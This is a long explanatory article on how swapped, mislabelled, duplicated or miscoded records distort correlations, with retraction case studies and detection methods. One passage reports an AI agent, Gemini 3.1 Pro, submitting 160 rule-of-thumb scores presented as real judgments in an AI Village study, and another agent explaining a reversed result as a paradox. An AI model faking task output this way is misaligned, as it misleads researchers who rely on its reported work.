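Mislabelling can create a correlation when the labels depend on the outcome. Suppose a treatment does nothing, outcomes follow a normal distribution, and half of the patients are labelled "treated". For 90% of the patients, the label is unrelated to the outcome. For the other 10%, the person assigning labels writes "treated" whenever the outcome is above average. In a normal distribution, patients above the average are on average 0.8 standard deviations above it, and the others are 0.8 below. The labelled groups therefore differ by 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to r = 0.08.

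Some evidence suggests that readers do this without meaning to. In Farahat's audit, one person judged whether jobs were remote, sometimes with the salaries visible and sometimes with them hidden. The slope relating these judgments to pay was about three times as steep when the salaries were visible. Farahat calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive.

Errors in the outcome can have the same effect if they depend on the group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case in which a language model's estimates of people's answers are δ/2 too high for one group and δ/2 too low for another of the same size. The errors cancel in the overall mean, but the difference between the groups is off by δ.

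If the rater were too generous to everyone by the same amount, neither r nor b would change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated data, in which a systematic error in x that preserved the order of the observations left the slope essentially unchanged. But an error that doubles every x also preserves the order, and it halves b.

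The overall accuracy of a set of labels is a poor guide to how much their errors distort an estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates three annotators whose labels serve as the outcome in a regression with a true effect of 1.0. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which reduced the estimate to about 0.62. The other two made fewer errors, but theirs were systematic and distorted the estimate more.

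### Missing-value codes read as numbers

The clinic uses 99 as a missing-value code, and the software of Robach and colleagues uses 0. Treating such codes as ordinary numbers adds a group of identical and often extreme values to the column.

Let m be the share of records with the code and d its distance from the variable's average, measured in standard deviations. If the values are missing at random and only one of the two variables is affected, the expected correlation is

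$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{1+md^2}}$$

If 5% of a variable's values are missing and are recorded as a code five standard deviations from the average, r falls to 65% of its true size. If the variable is x, the slope falls further, to 1/(1 + md²) of its true size, or 44%, where m is the fraction of values missing and d is the code's distance from the average in standard deviations.

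Values are often not missing at random, and then a missing-value code such as 99 can inflate the result instead. If the clinic's patients without a mobility score had attended more physiotherapy than average, their 99s would have added several points in the upper right of the graph. That would explain why the slope was 0.418 with the codes and 0.231 without them.

The most dangerous case is a code that appears in both columns for the same people, perhaps because they missed an appointment. Even if the two variables are unrelated, and the code is equally far from both averages, the expected correlation is

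$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{md^2}{1+md^2}$$

With m = 5% and d = 5 this is 0.56. In a table of 60 patients, three missed appointments could produce a correlation with a p-value far below 0.001. If one column uses 99 and the other −99, the false correlation is negative.

### Duplicated records

A merge can also repeat records. If the clinic's follow-up file contains three identical rows for each patient, joining it to the table of physiotherapy hours turns 60 rows into 180. Repeating every row k times multiplies S_xy, S_xx and S_yy by k, and these factors cancel, so r and b stay exactly the same. But the formula for the standard error counts each copy as another patient. The t statistic grows by a factor of

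$$\sqrt{\frac{kn-2}{n-2}}\approx\sqrt{k}$$

Fox (2014), in *proportional weights*, demonstrates the effect of duplication in R with six data points. Entering each one twice leaves the coefficient at 1.047 but raises t from 28.07 to 44.37, a factor of √(10/4), or 1.58. With so few rows, this factor is noticeably larger than √2.

Tripling the rows of the clinic's corrected table would leave b at 0.231 but raise t from 1.16 to about 2.04 and lower the p-value from 0.25 to 0.04. A checker who recomputed only the coefficient would find an exact match and miss the duplication.

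Merges often repeat some records more than others. If the agent doesn't add up each patient's sessions before joining the files, a patient with 30 sessions takes up 30 rows and a patient with two sessions takes up two. The coefficient also changes, because patients with more sessions have more influence on it.

In *Bias and efficiency loss in regression estimates due to duplicated observations*, Sarracino and Mikucka (2017) simulated duplication in a survey of 1,500 people by replacing randomly chosen records with copies of others. When seven records each appeared five times, about 2% of the sample, the risk of a biased estimate was between 11% and 20%, depending on which records were duplicated. Earlier research they cite found duplicates in 162 of 1,721 national surveys. In most surveys they made up less than 1% of the sample, but in one from Ecuador they made up 60%.

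### A mislabelled control variable

Random errors in a predictor weaken its measured association with the outcome when it is the only predictor, but in multiple regression they can make an association look stronger than it is.

Suppose physiotherapy has no effect on mobility, but patients with mild illness attend more hours of it and score higher on mobility. Hours and mobility are then correlated because of severity, and controlling for severity should remove the correlation. If some severity labels are wrong, controlling for them removes only part of the correlation.

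Let ρ be the correlation between hours and true severity, γ the correlation between mobility and true severity, and c the correlation between the true and recorded severity labels. Measure everything in standard deviations, and code mild illness as the higher value so that ρ and γ are positive. If the label errors are random, the coefficient for hours after controlling for the recorded severity is

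$$b_{\text{hours}}=\gamma\rho\,\frac{1-c^2}{1-c^2\rho^2}$$

With perfect labels, c = 1 and the coefficient is zero, as it should be. With equally many mild and severe patients and 10% of the labels flipped (q = 0.1), c = 1 − 2q = 0.8. If ρ and γ are both 0.5, the coefficient is 0.25 without any control and 0.11 after controlling for the mislabelled severity. So 43% of the false effect remains, but the analysis will still be reported as having "controlled for severity".

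The faulty control can also give the coefficient the wrong sign. If the true coefficient for physiotherapy were −0.05, meaning that more physiotherapy lowered mobility, the estimate would be about +0.06. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the general rule that error in one predictor typically biases all the slopes, unless that predictor is uncorrelated with the others.

### Why a large sample helps with one error and not with another

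The formula for a single swap also shows why its effect fades. Since √(S_xx S_yy) equals (n − 1) times the two standard deviations, it can be written as

$$\Delta r=-\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{x_i-x_j}{SD(x)}\cdot\frac{y_i-y_j}{SD(y)}$$

In the eight-record example, the swapped patients are 2.9 standard deviations apart on x and 2.0 on y. The swap changes the correlation by the product of these distances, about 5.8, divided by 7. In a table of 8,000 records, swapping two patients who are equally far apart gives the same product, but it is divided by 7,999, so the correlation changes far less.

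When errors affect a fixed share of the records, their effect on r doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because the number of bad records grows too. The table compares the effects of three errors with the chance variation in r, measured as the standard deviation of r when the true correlation is zero, 1/√(n − 1).

| Records | Chance variation in r | One swap like the one above | 10% random mismatches, true r = 0.27 | 10% of labels based on the outcome, true r = 0 |
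|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.83 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| 8,000 | 0.011 | 0.0007 | −0.03 | +0.08 |

A bad swap can outweigh chance variation in eight records, but not in 8,000. The two systematic errors are too small to notice in eight records but outweigh chance in 8,000. The labels based on the outcome give t = 0.6 for 60 patients, which is too weak to report, but t = 7 for 8,000, which looks like overwhelming evidence for a treatment that does nothing. A one-row shift in an unordered file destroys the correlation at any sample size because it mismatches every record.

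A larger sample makes a systematic error more convincing, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Farahat drew 200 samples from the LinkedIn data, each as large as the original, and computed the usual 95% interval for each from the language model's labels. None of the intervals contained the true coefficient.

A single bad record can ruin a large analysis if its values are extreme enough. A swap only moves values that were already in the column, but a missing-value code can lie far outside the real range. Suppose 8,000 people have two unrelated scores, each with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If one person has the code 999 in both columns, which is 95 standard deviations from each average, the correlation is about 0.53.

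## How have label errors reversed real findings?

In December 2018, the medical journal JAMA published a trial of a support programme for patients hospitalized with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half of the 240 patients received three months of help from specially trained nurses, and the other half received usual care. Over six months, patients in the programme reportedly averaged 0.72 COPD-related hospital stays and emergency visits, against 1.40 under usual care. Ten months later, the researchers retracted the paper because they had mixed up the labels for the two groups, and patients in the programme had nearly twice as many of these events as those under usual care.

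The error came from a routine recoding step. The randomization file recorded the groups as 1 and 2, but the analysis needed 0 and 1. Aboumatar and Wise explain in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) that the recoding swapped the two groups. The analyst ran some test programs, but their output didn't reveal the reversal because it showed only a variable called "arm", without the names of the groups.

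| Outcome | Published in 2018 | Corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays and emergency visits per patient, programme against usual care | 0.72 against 1.40 | 1.40 against 0.72 |
| Difference in a 100-point quality-of-life score (higher is worse) | −6.69 (95% interval −12.97 to −0.40) | 5.18 (−2.15 to 12.51) |

According to AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019), the corrected difference in the first outcome is 0.68 events per patient (p = 0.004). Reversing a group code doesn't change the p-value, so the evidence for harm is about as strong as the evidence for benefit had seemed.

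Correcting the group code alone would have changed the result for the second outcome from −6.69 to +6.69, a statistically significant harm to quality of life. But the researchers also repeated all the data preparation, and two biostatisticians programmed the main analysis independently. The team found that the original code had given the worst possible score, 100, to patients with missing scores who died after the six-month study period. Those scores should have stayed missing. With both errors corrected, the interval includes zero, so fixing only the group code would have led the team to another wrong claim.

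Aboumatar and Wise don't explain how the team first noticed the problem. Their statistics centre now compares the group assignments with a separate list from the trial team at the beginning and end of every analysis program.

### When only some participants change places

A partial swap is harder to interpret than a complete one. In January 2024, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a trial in which e-cigarettes helped smokers quit at least about as well as a prescription drug, and better than nicotine gum. When the researchers began a second analysis of the same data, they found that 109 members of the gum group had been recorded in the e-cigarette group, and 109 the other way round. The swap left the group sizes unchanged, so counting the participants would not have exposed the error.

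The paper was retracted two months after publication. Zhao Liu, who led the research, told Retraction Watch that correcting the groups changed the main results (*Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA*, 2024). Neither Liu's statement nor the retraction notice includes the corrected figures, so readers can't tell whether vaping's advantage over gum disappeared, reversed or grew.

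Correcting the labels could well have increased the apparent advantage of e-cigarettes, since random label flips shrink a difference as long as most labels are right. But if the misplacement was related to whether participants quit, it could have created the advantage. The retraction notice also mentions discrepancies in the calculations. The published trial therefore no longer supports the claim about e-cigarettes, but its retraction doesn't show that the claim is false.

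### A political scale read backwards

When several papers use the same dataset, one reversed code can affect them all. A 2010 paper reported that people who score high on psychoticism hold more conservative political views. (Psychoticism is a personality trait associated with tough-mindedness and risk-taking, and a high score doesn't mean that someone is psychotic.) In these data, high scorers were actually more liberal. Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin (2016), in *Corrigendum to “The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes”*, explain that their codebook described the political items as coded in the opposite direction from the raw data. Three later papers repeated the error.

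The data came from American and Australian surveys that began in the 1980s. Other researchers combined them in the 2000s, and the faulty codebook arose when someone extracted the variables for this project. The error also reversed the results for neuroticism and for social desirability, the tendency to claim good qualities one doesn't have. The papers linked both traits to liberal views, but in the data they were associated with conservative ones.

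Steven Ludeke noticed the problem as a graduate student. He told Retraction Watch that the mistake was immediately obvious because he had recently read many other papers on social desirability and politics. He and a colleague, Stig Rasmussen, later described the likely error in a manuscript, and the original researchers confirmed it by checking the first copies of the data.

The two sides disagreed about how much the error mattered. Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin had used twins to estimate how much of the link between personality and politics comes from genes and how much from the environment. The sign of the link doesn't affect those shares. Suppose the covariance (the unstandardized form of the correlation) is 0.3, with 0.2 from genes and 0.1 from the environment. Reversing the political scale changes these to −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so genes still account for two-thirds. The researchers therefore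 kept their main conclusion, that personality does not simply cause political attitudes.

Ludeke accepted that the main result was unaffected but pointed out that these were some of the largest correlations between personality and politics ever reported, and that other researchers had cited them often. Both points are fair, because "Psychoticism goes with conservatism" and "the link is mostly genetic" are separate claims, and a checker should judge each separately.

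### The Duke cancer predictions

Correcting the labels sometimes eliminates a finding instead of reversing it. In 2006, researchers at Duke University published a method for predicting which cancer patients would respond to a drug. They chose the laboratory-grown cancer cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to the drug, and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then trained a model on those genes and applied it to patients. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work, and clinical trials were using the predictions to assign treatments.

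The Duke group's papers left out many of the processing steps, so Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, inferred those steps by matching the published numbers and images to public data.

An early clue was the number of patients labeled sensitive or resistant to the drug doxorubicin. The Duke paper reported tests on samples from 122 patients, 23 sensitive and 99 resistant. The public data it cited also covered 122 patients, but 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant. When Baggerly, Coombes and a colleague suggested in 2007 that the labels were reversed, two of the Duke researchers replied that the labels were accurate.

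The Duke group had posted a data file without gene or cell line names. Baggerly and Coombes identified all 22 cell lines used to train the model by comparing the file's rows with public measurements. The training labels were backwards. One of the lines labelled "sensitive" to doxorubicin was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

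Only 84 of the 122 samples in the test data were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke group's 2008 correction gave a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of those were repeats, and six samples carried both labels. At least 29 of the 80 distinct samples were labelled resistant, although the study that collected them had classed them as sensitive.

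The predictor for a second drug, cisplatin, listed the wrong genes. When Baggerly and Coombes plotted the 45 reported genes, the sensitive and resistant cells looked much the same. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the two groups separated clearly, and the Duke group's software reproduced the published image exactly. Someone had evidently shifted the list by one row. The predictor for a third drug, pemetrexed, had the same shift, and its sensitive and resistant labels were also reversed. A lung cancer trial was using the cisplatin predictor to choose which of these two drugs patients would receive. Baggerly and Coombes warned that if the general approach worked, the pemetrexed reversal could result in patients getting the wrong treatment.

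The best published result was for a fourth drug, cyclophosphamide, for which a validation study reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.943. Like concordance, AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, and guessing gives 0.5. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 from their closest reconstruction. Reversing the predictions would raise that only to 0.652, so a label reversal can't explain the published figure. A more basic problem is that the cell lines could not have shown which cells were sensitive to cyclophosphamide, because the drug has no direct effect on cells in a dish until the body has converted it into its active form.

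The labels also changed from one publication to the next. For every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one source, at least one source had the groups reversed. For doxorubicin, the labels were apparently reversed in the 2006 paper and correct in a 2008 paper, yet both papers reported predictions better than chance (p = 0.024 and p = 0.01). If the predictions used the labels shown, a method that worked should have failed badly in one of them. When Baggerly and Coombes followed the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

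They trace many such mistakes to data becoming separated from their descriptions, for example when an analyst uses 0 and 1 instead of "sensitive" and "resistant". The COPD trial went wrong in the same way. Storing the group's name in the table takes little effort and would have made both reversals much easier to see.

### Why the wrong results seemed plausible

Cisplatin damages DNA, and cancer cells can resist it by repairing the damage. The researchers cited two DNA-repair genes on their list, ERCC1 and ERCC4, as a plausible biological reason to believe the cisplatin predictor. But after undoing the one-row shift, Baggerly and Coombes could match only 41 of the list's 45 entries. The other four were two entries for ERCC1, one for ERCC4 and one for another gene associated with DNA repair. The software had not selected any of these four, and two of them referred to measurements that weren't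 on the type of chip used.

A theory also supported the reversed personality result. Some of the psychoticism questions, such as whether respondents would like other people to be afraid of them, suggest authoritarianism, which usually goes with conservatism. According to Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin, they and the reviewers of all the papers therefore thought the correlation seemed consistent with the literature.

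Explanations for the COPD trial's new result appeared along with the correction. AJMC reports that the extra hospital visits were concentrated among patients who were actively involved in their own care. Perhaps they had put off seeking help, or had become more alert to their symptoms. An editorial suggested that frequent contact with nurses had made patients anxious. Any of these explanations may be true, but a finding that the programme kept people out of hospital would have been just as easy to explain.

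A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a correlation has the right sign. This matters especially with AI research agents, which can explain either sign in seconds. The agent in the eye-treatment study explained a reversed result by calling it a paradox. Comparing results with outside information was more useful in these cases. Ludeke knew what earlier surveys had found, and the Duke critics had the patient counts from the original dataset.

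### Label errors in AI experiments

Mislabelled inputs can also mislead people who study AI models. One researcher tested whether a chatbot that has given wrong answers becomes more likely to give another, by showing it conversations with up to ten wrong answers and then asking a new question. At first, the number of earlier mistakes made almost no difference. The researcher took this as strong evidence against the theory that a language model continues whatever character the conversation has established.

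The code had labelled the model's earlier answers as system messages, which normally carry the operator's instructions, instead of as its own replies. After the researcher fixed this, the error rate rose with the number of earlier mistakes. Under seven of the ten sets of instructions, the rate stayed near zero for up to two mistakes and climbed to about 60% at ten. The new result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. The original write-up had noted that the error rates were suspiciously low and that the researcher might have been calling the model incorrectly. Recalculating the rates from the saved answers would not have exposed the bug, because the answers were real responses to the wrong input.

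Sometimes the data has no labels. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes a study from the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest in which language-model agents with their own computers work together on open-ended goals. The agents tried to find out how far people trust recommendations from an AI. They recruited 39 participants but left out the experimental condition, the part of the survey that was supposed to differ between people.

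The agents discovered this only when one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, exported the responses. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary written by a language model, adds that the agents had planned 18 conditions and 126 participants. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year to help assign people to conditions, but the agents never built the assignment step. If they had assigned people and only lost the labels, they might have recovered the labels from the digits. Because they hadn't assigned anyone, there were no groups to compare. Even a working assignment would have left only about two people in each condition.

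The AI Village agents did better with a research project in May 2026. Four models answered the same 30 prompts and then scored one another's answers, to test whether AI judges favour their own work. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026), also written by a language model, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted 160 scores it had generated with a rule of thumb instead of judging the answers. GPT-5.5 caught them. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*, a profile of that agent, calls the scores only "possibly random-or-heuristic".

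The main result also changed during the project, but because of new data. When the agents added scores from the fourth judge, Kimi K2.6, the judges' average preference for their own answers fell to 0.0039 points (p = 0.96). Kimi had rated its own answers almost three points lower than the others' answers, largely because about 11 of its 30 answers responded to the wrong prompts. The near-zero average is therefore poor evidence that the judges were impartial. When the agents separately tested the effect of the author's name, Claude and Gemini still gave higher scores to answers that carried their own names.

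The project also found that Gemini correctly recognized 87% of its own answers, but that figure has to be compared with how often it claimed answers it hadn't written. It named itself as the author of 106 of the 120 answers in the test. If 30 of the 120 were its own, it claimed about 26 of them and about 80 of the other 90, or 89%, so it was no better at telling its own work from others' than a program that always gives the same name.

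AI Digest's summary mentions no correlation that changed because someone corrected swapped or mislabelled records. The closest documented case in an AI agent's work is a correlation reported by Kosmos, which an evaluator refuted because the agent had mixed up some of the mice's values.

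## How are faulty records found?

Ludeke spotted the reversed political scale after reading many other papers on the subject. A checker without that background can still look for faulty records by running a fixed series of tests, starting with those that take a minute.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts before and after each merge | Lost and duplicated records | Swaps, which leave the count unchanged |
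| Uniqueness of the key | Two patients with the same number | A wrong value under the right number |
| Random rows against the source | Any common error, whatever its effect on the result | Rare errors, and errors already in the source |
| Relationships with a known sign | Reversed scales, scrambled joins | A few swaps in a large table |
| Scatter plot | Missing-value codes, mixed units | Exact duplicates, which print as one point |
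| Leaving out one record at a time | A single extreme record | Pairs of bad records that hide each other |
| Search over swaps | Swaps that weakened a relationship | Swaps that strengthened it |

### Counts, keys and a random sample

In the clinic's data, 60 of the 66 physiotherapy patients have a follow-up score, so joining the two files should give 60 rows. If the join gives 180, the follow-up file probably contains repeated records. If it gives 52, the join has lost eight patients, perhaps because patient numbers have leading zeros in only one file. *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data contaminated by mismatch* (2020) calls such losses missed matches. Mismatches, which join records from different patients, often leave the row count unchanged. Three lost patients and three duplicates would also give 60 rows, so the checker should also count the unmatched records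 in each file.

The next test is whether each patient number is unique. If both branches have a patient 14, a database join on the number alone produces four rows for these two people. Two of those rows are wrong, and the error shows in the row count. A spreadsheet lookup returns only the first match, so the row count stays at 60 and the error shows only in a list of repeated numbers.

Merging files on a key that several records share, such as a zip code, can pair the wrong records. For *A Pseudo-Likelihood Approach to Linear Regression with Partially Shuffled Data* (2019), researchers split a file of wage data in two and rejoined the parts by zip code, which mismatched about 13% of the records. Their statistical method estimated the share at 14% and produced coefficients close to those from the intact file. An analyst who has only a merged file can therefore sometimes correct for mismatches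 without seeing the originals.

Comparing random rows with the source takes longer, but it finds errors that strengthen a result just as easily as errors that weaken it. If a share m of the rows is wrong, a random sample of k rows from a large table includes at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

Checking 20 random rows against the source will find at least one error 88% of the time if 10% of the rows are wrong, but only 33% of the time if 2% are. If 60 random rows are all correct, an error rate above 5% is unlikely. Samples of this size would almost certainly miss a single swap among 8,000 records, because only two rows are wrong. The check also requires a source that predates the error. If a clerk typed two scores into each other's rows, the clinic's file will match the agent's table, and only the paper forms will show the swap.

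The checker can then compute a few correlations whose expected sign is clear. Older patients usually have lower mobility, for example, so a positive correlation between age and mobility suggests a reversed scale, and a correlation near zero suggests a scrambled join. The checker should not use the relationship that the agent reports, because its sign is still to be established.

### Why outlier tests miss the swaps that strengthen a result

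The last three tests mainly check for records that don't fit the trend. How well they work depends on how the error changed the correlation, as the eight patients from the earlier example show. The two versions of their data below differ only in the y values of patients 1 and 8. A residual is a patient's vertical distance from the best-fitting line.

| Patient (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
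|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y in the weak version (r = 0.07) | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Residual | 2.75 | −3.32 | −0.39 | −1.46 | 1.46 | 0.39 | 3.32 | −2.75 |
| y in the strong version (r = 0.90) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Residual | 0.67 | −1.24 | 0.86 | −1.05 | 1.05 | −0.86 | 1.24 | −0.67 |

Suppose the strong version is correct and a swap has turned it into the weak one. On a scatter plot, patients 2 to 7 rise along a line, while patients 1 and 8 lie in opposite corners. The residuals are less helpful because the two wrong points have pulled the fitted line almost flat, so the largest residuals belong to patients 2 and 7, whose values are correct.

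Leaving out one patient at a time doesn't settle which records are faulty either. Leaving out just patient 1 or just patient 8 raises r to 0.42, and leaving out just patient 2 or just patient 7 lowers it to −0.22. r returns to 0.90 only when the checker leaves out patients 1 and 8 together. Both of those patients are 6.6 points away from a line fitted to the other six, and none of the six is more than 1.3 points away from it.

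A search over swaps can find such a pair automatically. *Linear regression with partially mismatched data* (Mazumder and Wang, 2021) describes an algorithm that considers every possible swap, makes the one that most reduces the sum of squared residuals, and repeats until the gains become negligible. In the weak version, it would start by swapping patients 1 and 8 back, which cuts the sum from 41.8 to 7.6. The next-best swap, patients 2 and 7, would cut it only to 17.6. A faster, approximate form of the algorithm handles about 10 million records in a few minutes.

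The algorithm needs a limit on how many records it may move. Mazumder and Wang assume that the analyst has a good estimate of the number of mismatches. Without a limit, the algorithm would go on to swap neighbouring patients and reach r = 1.00 after five swaps. Slawski and Ben-David proved that an unlimited search will almost always find a relationship, even when the data are pure noise.

Suppose instead that the table with the weak correlation is correct, and that swapping patients 1 and 8 produced the one with the strong correlation. In the wrong table, these two patients have the smallest residuals. Leaving out any one patient gives an r between 0.90 and 0.92, and leaving out both wrong records gives 0.90. The swap that raises r the most exchanges two neighbours and brings it only to 0.93. None of these results suggests an error. The same tests would have flagged the correct table, and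 a checker who "repaired" it by swapping patients 1 and 8 would have created the false correlation.

This happens because of how the residuals e relate to the correlation:

$$\sum_i e_i^2=S_{yy}(1-r^2)$$

Since a swap doesn't change S_yy, any swap that brings r closer to 1 or −1 reduces the sum of squared residuals. A test for large residuals will therefore mostly find swaps that weakened the relationship. If the checker corrects only those, the remaining errors will tend to exaggerate the result, even if the clerk's mistakes were random.

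A more cautious approach is to calculate how much the result could change if a few records were mismatched. *Finite-Sample Inference for Sparsely Permuted Linear Regression* (2026) gives confidence sets for regression coefficients that remain valid when up to a given number of records are mismatched. For the strong version of the eight records, undoing one unknown swap could give any of 28 other tables, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.93. With so few patients, the correlation depends heavily on accurate data entry.

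Identifying the actual error requires information from outside the two columns. Suppose each patient also took a second test that tracks y closely, with scores of 8, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 1. These scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the true y values but only 0.10 with the swapped ones, where patients 1 and 8 fall far from the pattern of the other patients. This check fails if the clerk also swapped the two patients' scores on the second test, because each patient's two scores will still match.

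If no such variable exists, the checker can take the records that contribute most to the correlation and check them against the source. In the strong version, patients 1, 2, 7 and 8 account for 35 of the 38 points in S_xy. Checking those four would reveal the swap. Checking only the largest residuals would miss it, because they belong to patients 2 and 7, whose records are correct.

### How geneticists check whether a sample matches itself

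Genetic studies often have hundreds of additional variables to check against. For each mouse, a laboratory may use DNA to record which gene variants it inherited, and RNA to measure how active its genes are. The laboratory processes the DNA and RNA samples separately, so a pipetting or labelling mistake can pair one mouse's DNA with another's RNA. It can check for these mix-ups because the activity of some genes depends so strongly on a nearby variant that one measurement largely predicts the other.

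Broman, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data*, used this to check a study of more than 500 mice, with gene activity measured in six tissues. Simplified slightly, their method has four steps:

1. Find genes whose activity depends very strongly on the variant the mouse carries. Each tissue had 45 to 115 usable positions in the genome.
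2. Predict each mouse's variant from its gene activity. The program finds the 40 mice with the most similar activity and accepts a variant if more than 80% of them share it.
3. Compare the predictions from every RNA sample with the variants in every DNA sample, and calculate the share that agree.
4. Check whether each DNA sample agrees best with the RNA that carries the same label. If it agrees poorly with that one but very well with another, relabel it. If it agrees with none, leave it out.

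A few wrong labels don't spoil the predictions, because the correctly labelled neighbours outvote them.

Of 554 DNA samples, 435 had the right label and 101 (18%) had the wrong one. The researchers discarded or could not verify the other 18. They could identify the correct label for 84 of the 101 mislabeled samples. Of the rest, 12 had no identifiable source and five were duplicates. Many of the errors formed long runs in which each sample was one or two wells away from its proper place, a typical result of pipetting mistakes. The same mismatches appeared in all six tissues, so the fault lay with the DNA samples.

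The corrections also improved results that were not used in the matching. A single gene determines whether these mice have tan or black coats, and the number of mice whose coat color contradicted their recorded variant of that gene fell from 47 to 7. The number of chromosomes with a fairly strong link to insulin levels rose from four to nine.

The first sign of sample mix-ups was that 32 mice had X-chromosome data that was impossible for their recorded sex. Checking for sex mismatches revealed only a small part of the problem, because neighbouring samples on the plates often came from mice of the same sex, and swapping those samples would not create a mismatch.

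Checking a single gene also misses many errors. At a typical position, a quarter of the mice carry two copies of one variant, a quarter carry two of the other, and half carry one of each, so a randomly mislabelled mouse still appears correct 3 times in 8. In the lecture notes *Sample mix-ups in eQTL data*, Broman counts 43 visible mismatches at one gene and multiplies by 8/3 to estimate about 115 mislabelled mice. The multiplier should be 8/5, because 5 in 8 errors are visible. This gives about 69, though any estimate from a single gene is rough.

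MixupMapper, a program from 2011, works in the other direction and predicts a gene's activity from the variant. If people with variant g have an average activity μ_g and a standard deviation σ_g, a sample with activity e scores

$$z=\frac{|e-\mu_g|}{\sigma_g}$$

The program averages these scores over many genes, adjusts for poor-quality samples, and picks the RNA sample with the lowest score as the best match for each DNA sample. In five public human datasets, 3% of the samples were mixed up, but in one group 20 of 87 were. After the developers relabelled or removed the faulty samples in that group, the number of detectable links between variants and gene activity rose from 138 to 418. According to *reGenotyper*, which presents a rival tool, MixupMapper can resolve a swap only if both samples are in the dataset, so it can't identify a sample that came from elsewhere.

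### How common are mislabelled samples?

The simplest genetic test compares a sample's recorded sex with the activity of three genes. XIST is active only in females, while KDM5D and RPS4Y1 are active only in males. Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, applied this test to 70 public datasets and found mismatches in 83 of 4,160 samples, spread over 32 of the datasets.

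The true number of mix-ups is probably higher, because the test can't detect a swap between two women or two men. When a dataset has similar numbers of each sex, only about half of all mix-ups change the apparent sex (Grinberg, 2015, *Highlight report*). However, some mismatches may come from a wrongly recorded sex rather than a misplaced sample. Toker and colleagues could separate the two explanations in four further datasets, because different laboratories had analyzed brain tissue from the same people. Two of these datasets contained mismatches, but for different people, and the other laboratories' results for those people agreed with the recorded sex. The samples had therefore probably been mixed up.

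Several other projects have estimated error rates. The links in the table are associations between gene variants and molecular measurements such as gene activity.

| Source | What it compared | Mislabelled | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broman and colleagues | DNA and RNA from mice | 18% of DNA samples | 7% more links to nearby variants, 37% more to distant ones |
| MixupMapper | DNA and RNA in five public datasets | 3% of samples | 15% more links in the affected datasets |
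| *DRAMS* | Several types of molecular data from one project | 12.5% of the data | 1.62-fold increase in links |
| Toker and colleagues | Recorded sex and sex-specific genes | 2% of samples, in 46% of datasets | Not measured |
| *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* | Recorded sex and sex inferred from gene activity | 2% of human samples, in 52% of studies | Not measured |

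These rates are for research data. *Idéfix*, which also uses genetic predictions to find mix-ups, cites an average rate of 3% for research datasets but 0.01% to 0.1% for diagnostic laboratories, where controls are stricter.

A low error rate can still remove many findings. When MixupMapper's developers deliberately mixed up 3% of the samples in clean datasets, they lost 13% of the detectable links on average. Random mismatches at that rate weaken each correlation by only about 3%, but many of the links had been barely strong enough to detect, so a small weakening was enough to hide them. Errors can also occur in the studies that depend most on the label. *Consensus Pituitary Atlas, a scalable resource for annotation, novel marker discovery* reports five mouse samples labeled with the wrong sex, two of them from a study of how a high-fat diet affects males and females differently.

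Broman and colleagues warn that relabelling samples can bias estimated effects upwards, because the method favours labels that make the data agree. They consider the risk small in their study because dozens of genes pointed clearly to one label. When the evidence is weaker, they suggest leaving the sample out, though that can also introduce some bias.

The same approach works for any two tables whose rows should describe the same people. A checker at the clinic could pair related columns, such as the diagnosis in the session file and the medication in the follow-up file, and test whether each patient's two rows match each other better than they match other patients' rows. This might show that one branch's records had shifted by a row, although a few such columns won't identify individuals as precisely as dozens of genes do.

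### Recovering the formula behind a column

When a column is calculated from others, even a single wrong value can stand out. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) used this to examine an influential 2002 article on procrastination by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. One of the article's studies compared two sections of an MIT course. Students in one section had evenly spaced deadlines for three papers, while those in the other set their own.

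The spreadsheet listed five component grades and a final grade for each student, but not the formula that connected them. Simonsohn and colleagues regressed the final grade on the five components. If a fixed set of weights had produced the final grades, R² should have been 100%, but it was 56.5%. The low R² could have had an innocent explanation, such as a teacher's discretion, a more complicated formula or a scrambled file.

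They then analyzed each section separately. For the students with evenly spaced deadlines, R² was exactly 100%. Four components had a weight of 0.2, participation had a weight of zero, and the intercept was 20. In other words, everyone had received full marks for participation:

$$\text{final grade}=\frac{\text{papers}+\text{B-points}+\text{project}+\text{exam}+100}{5}$$

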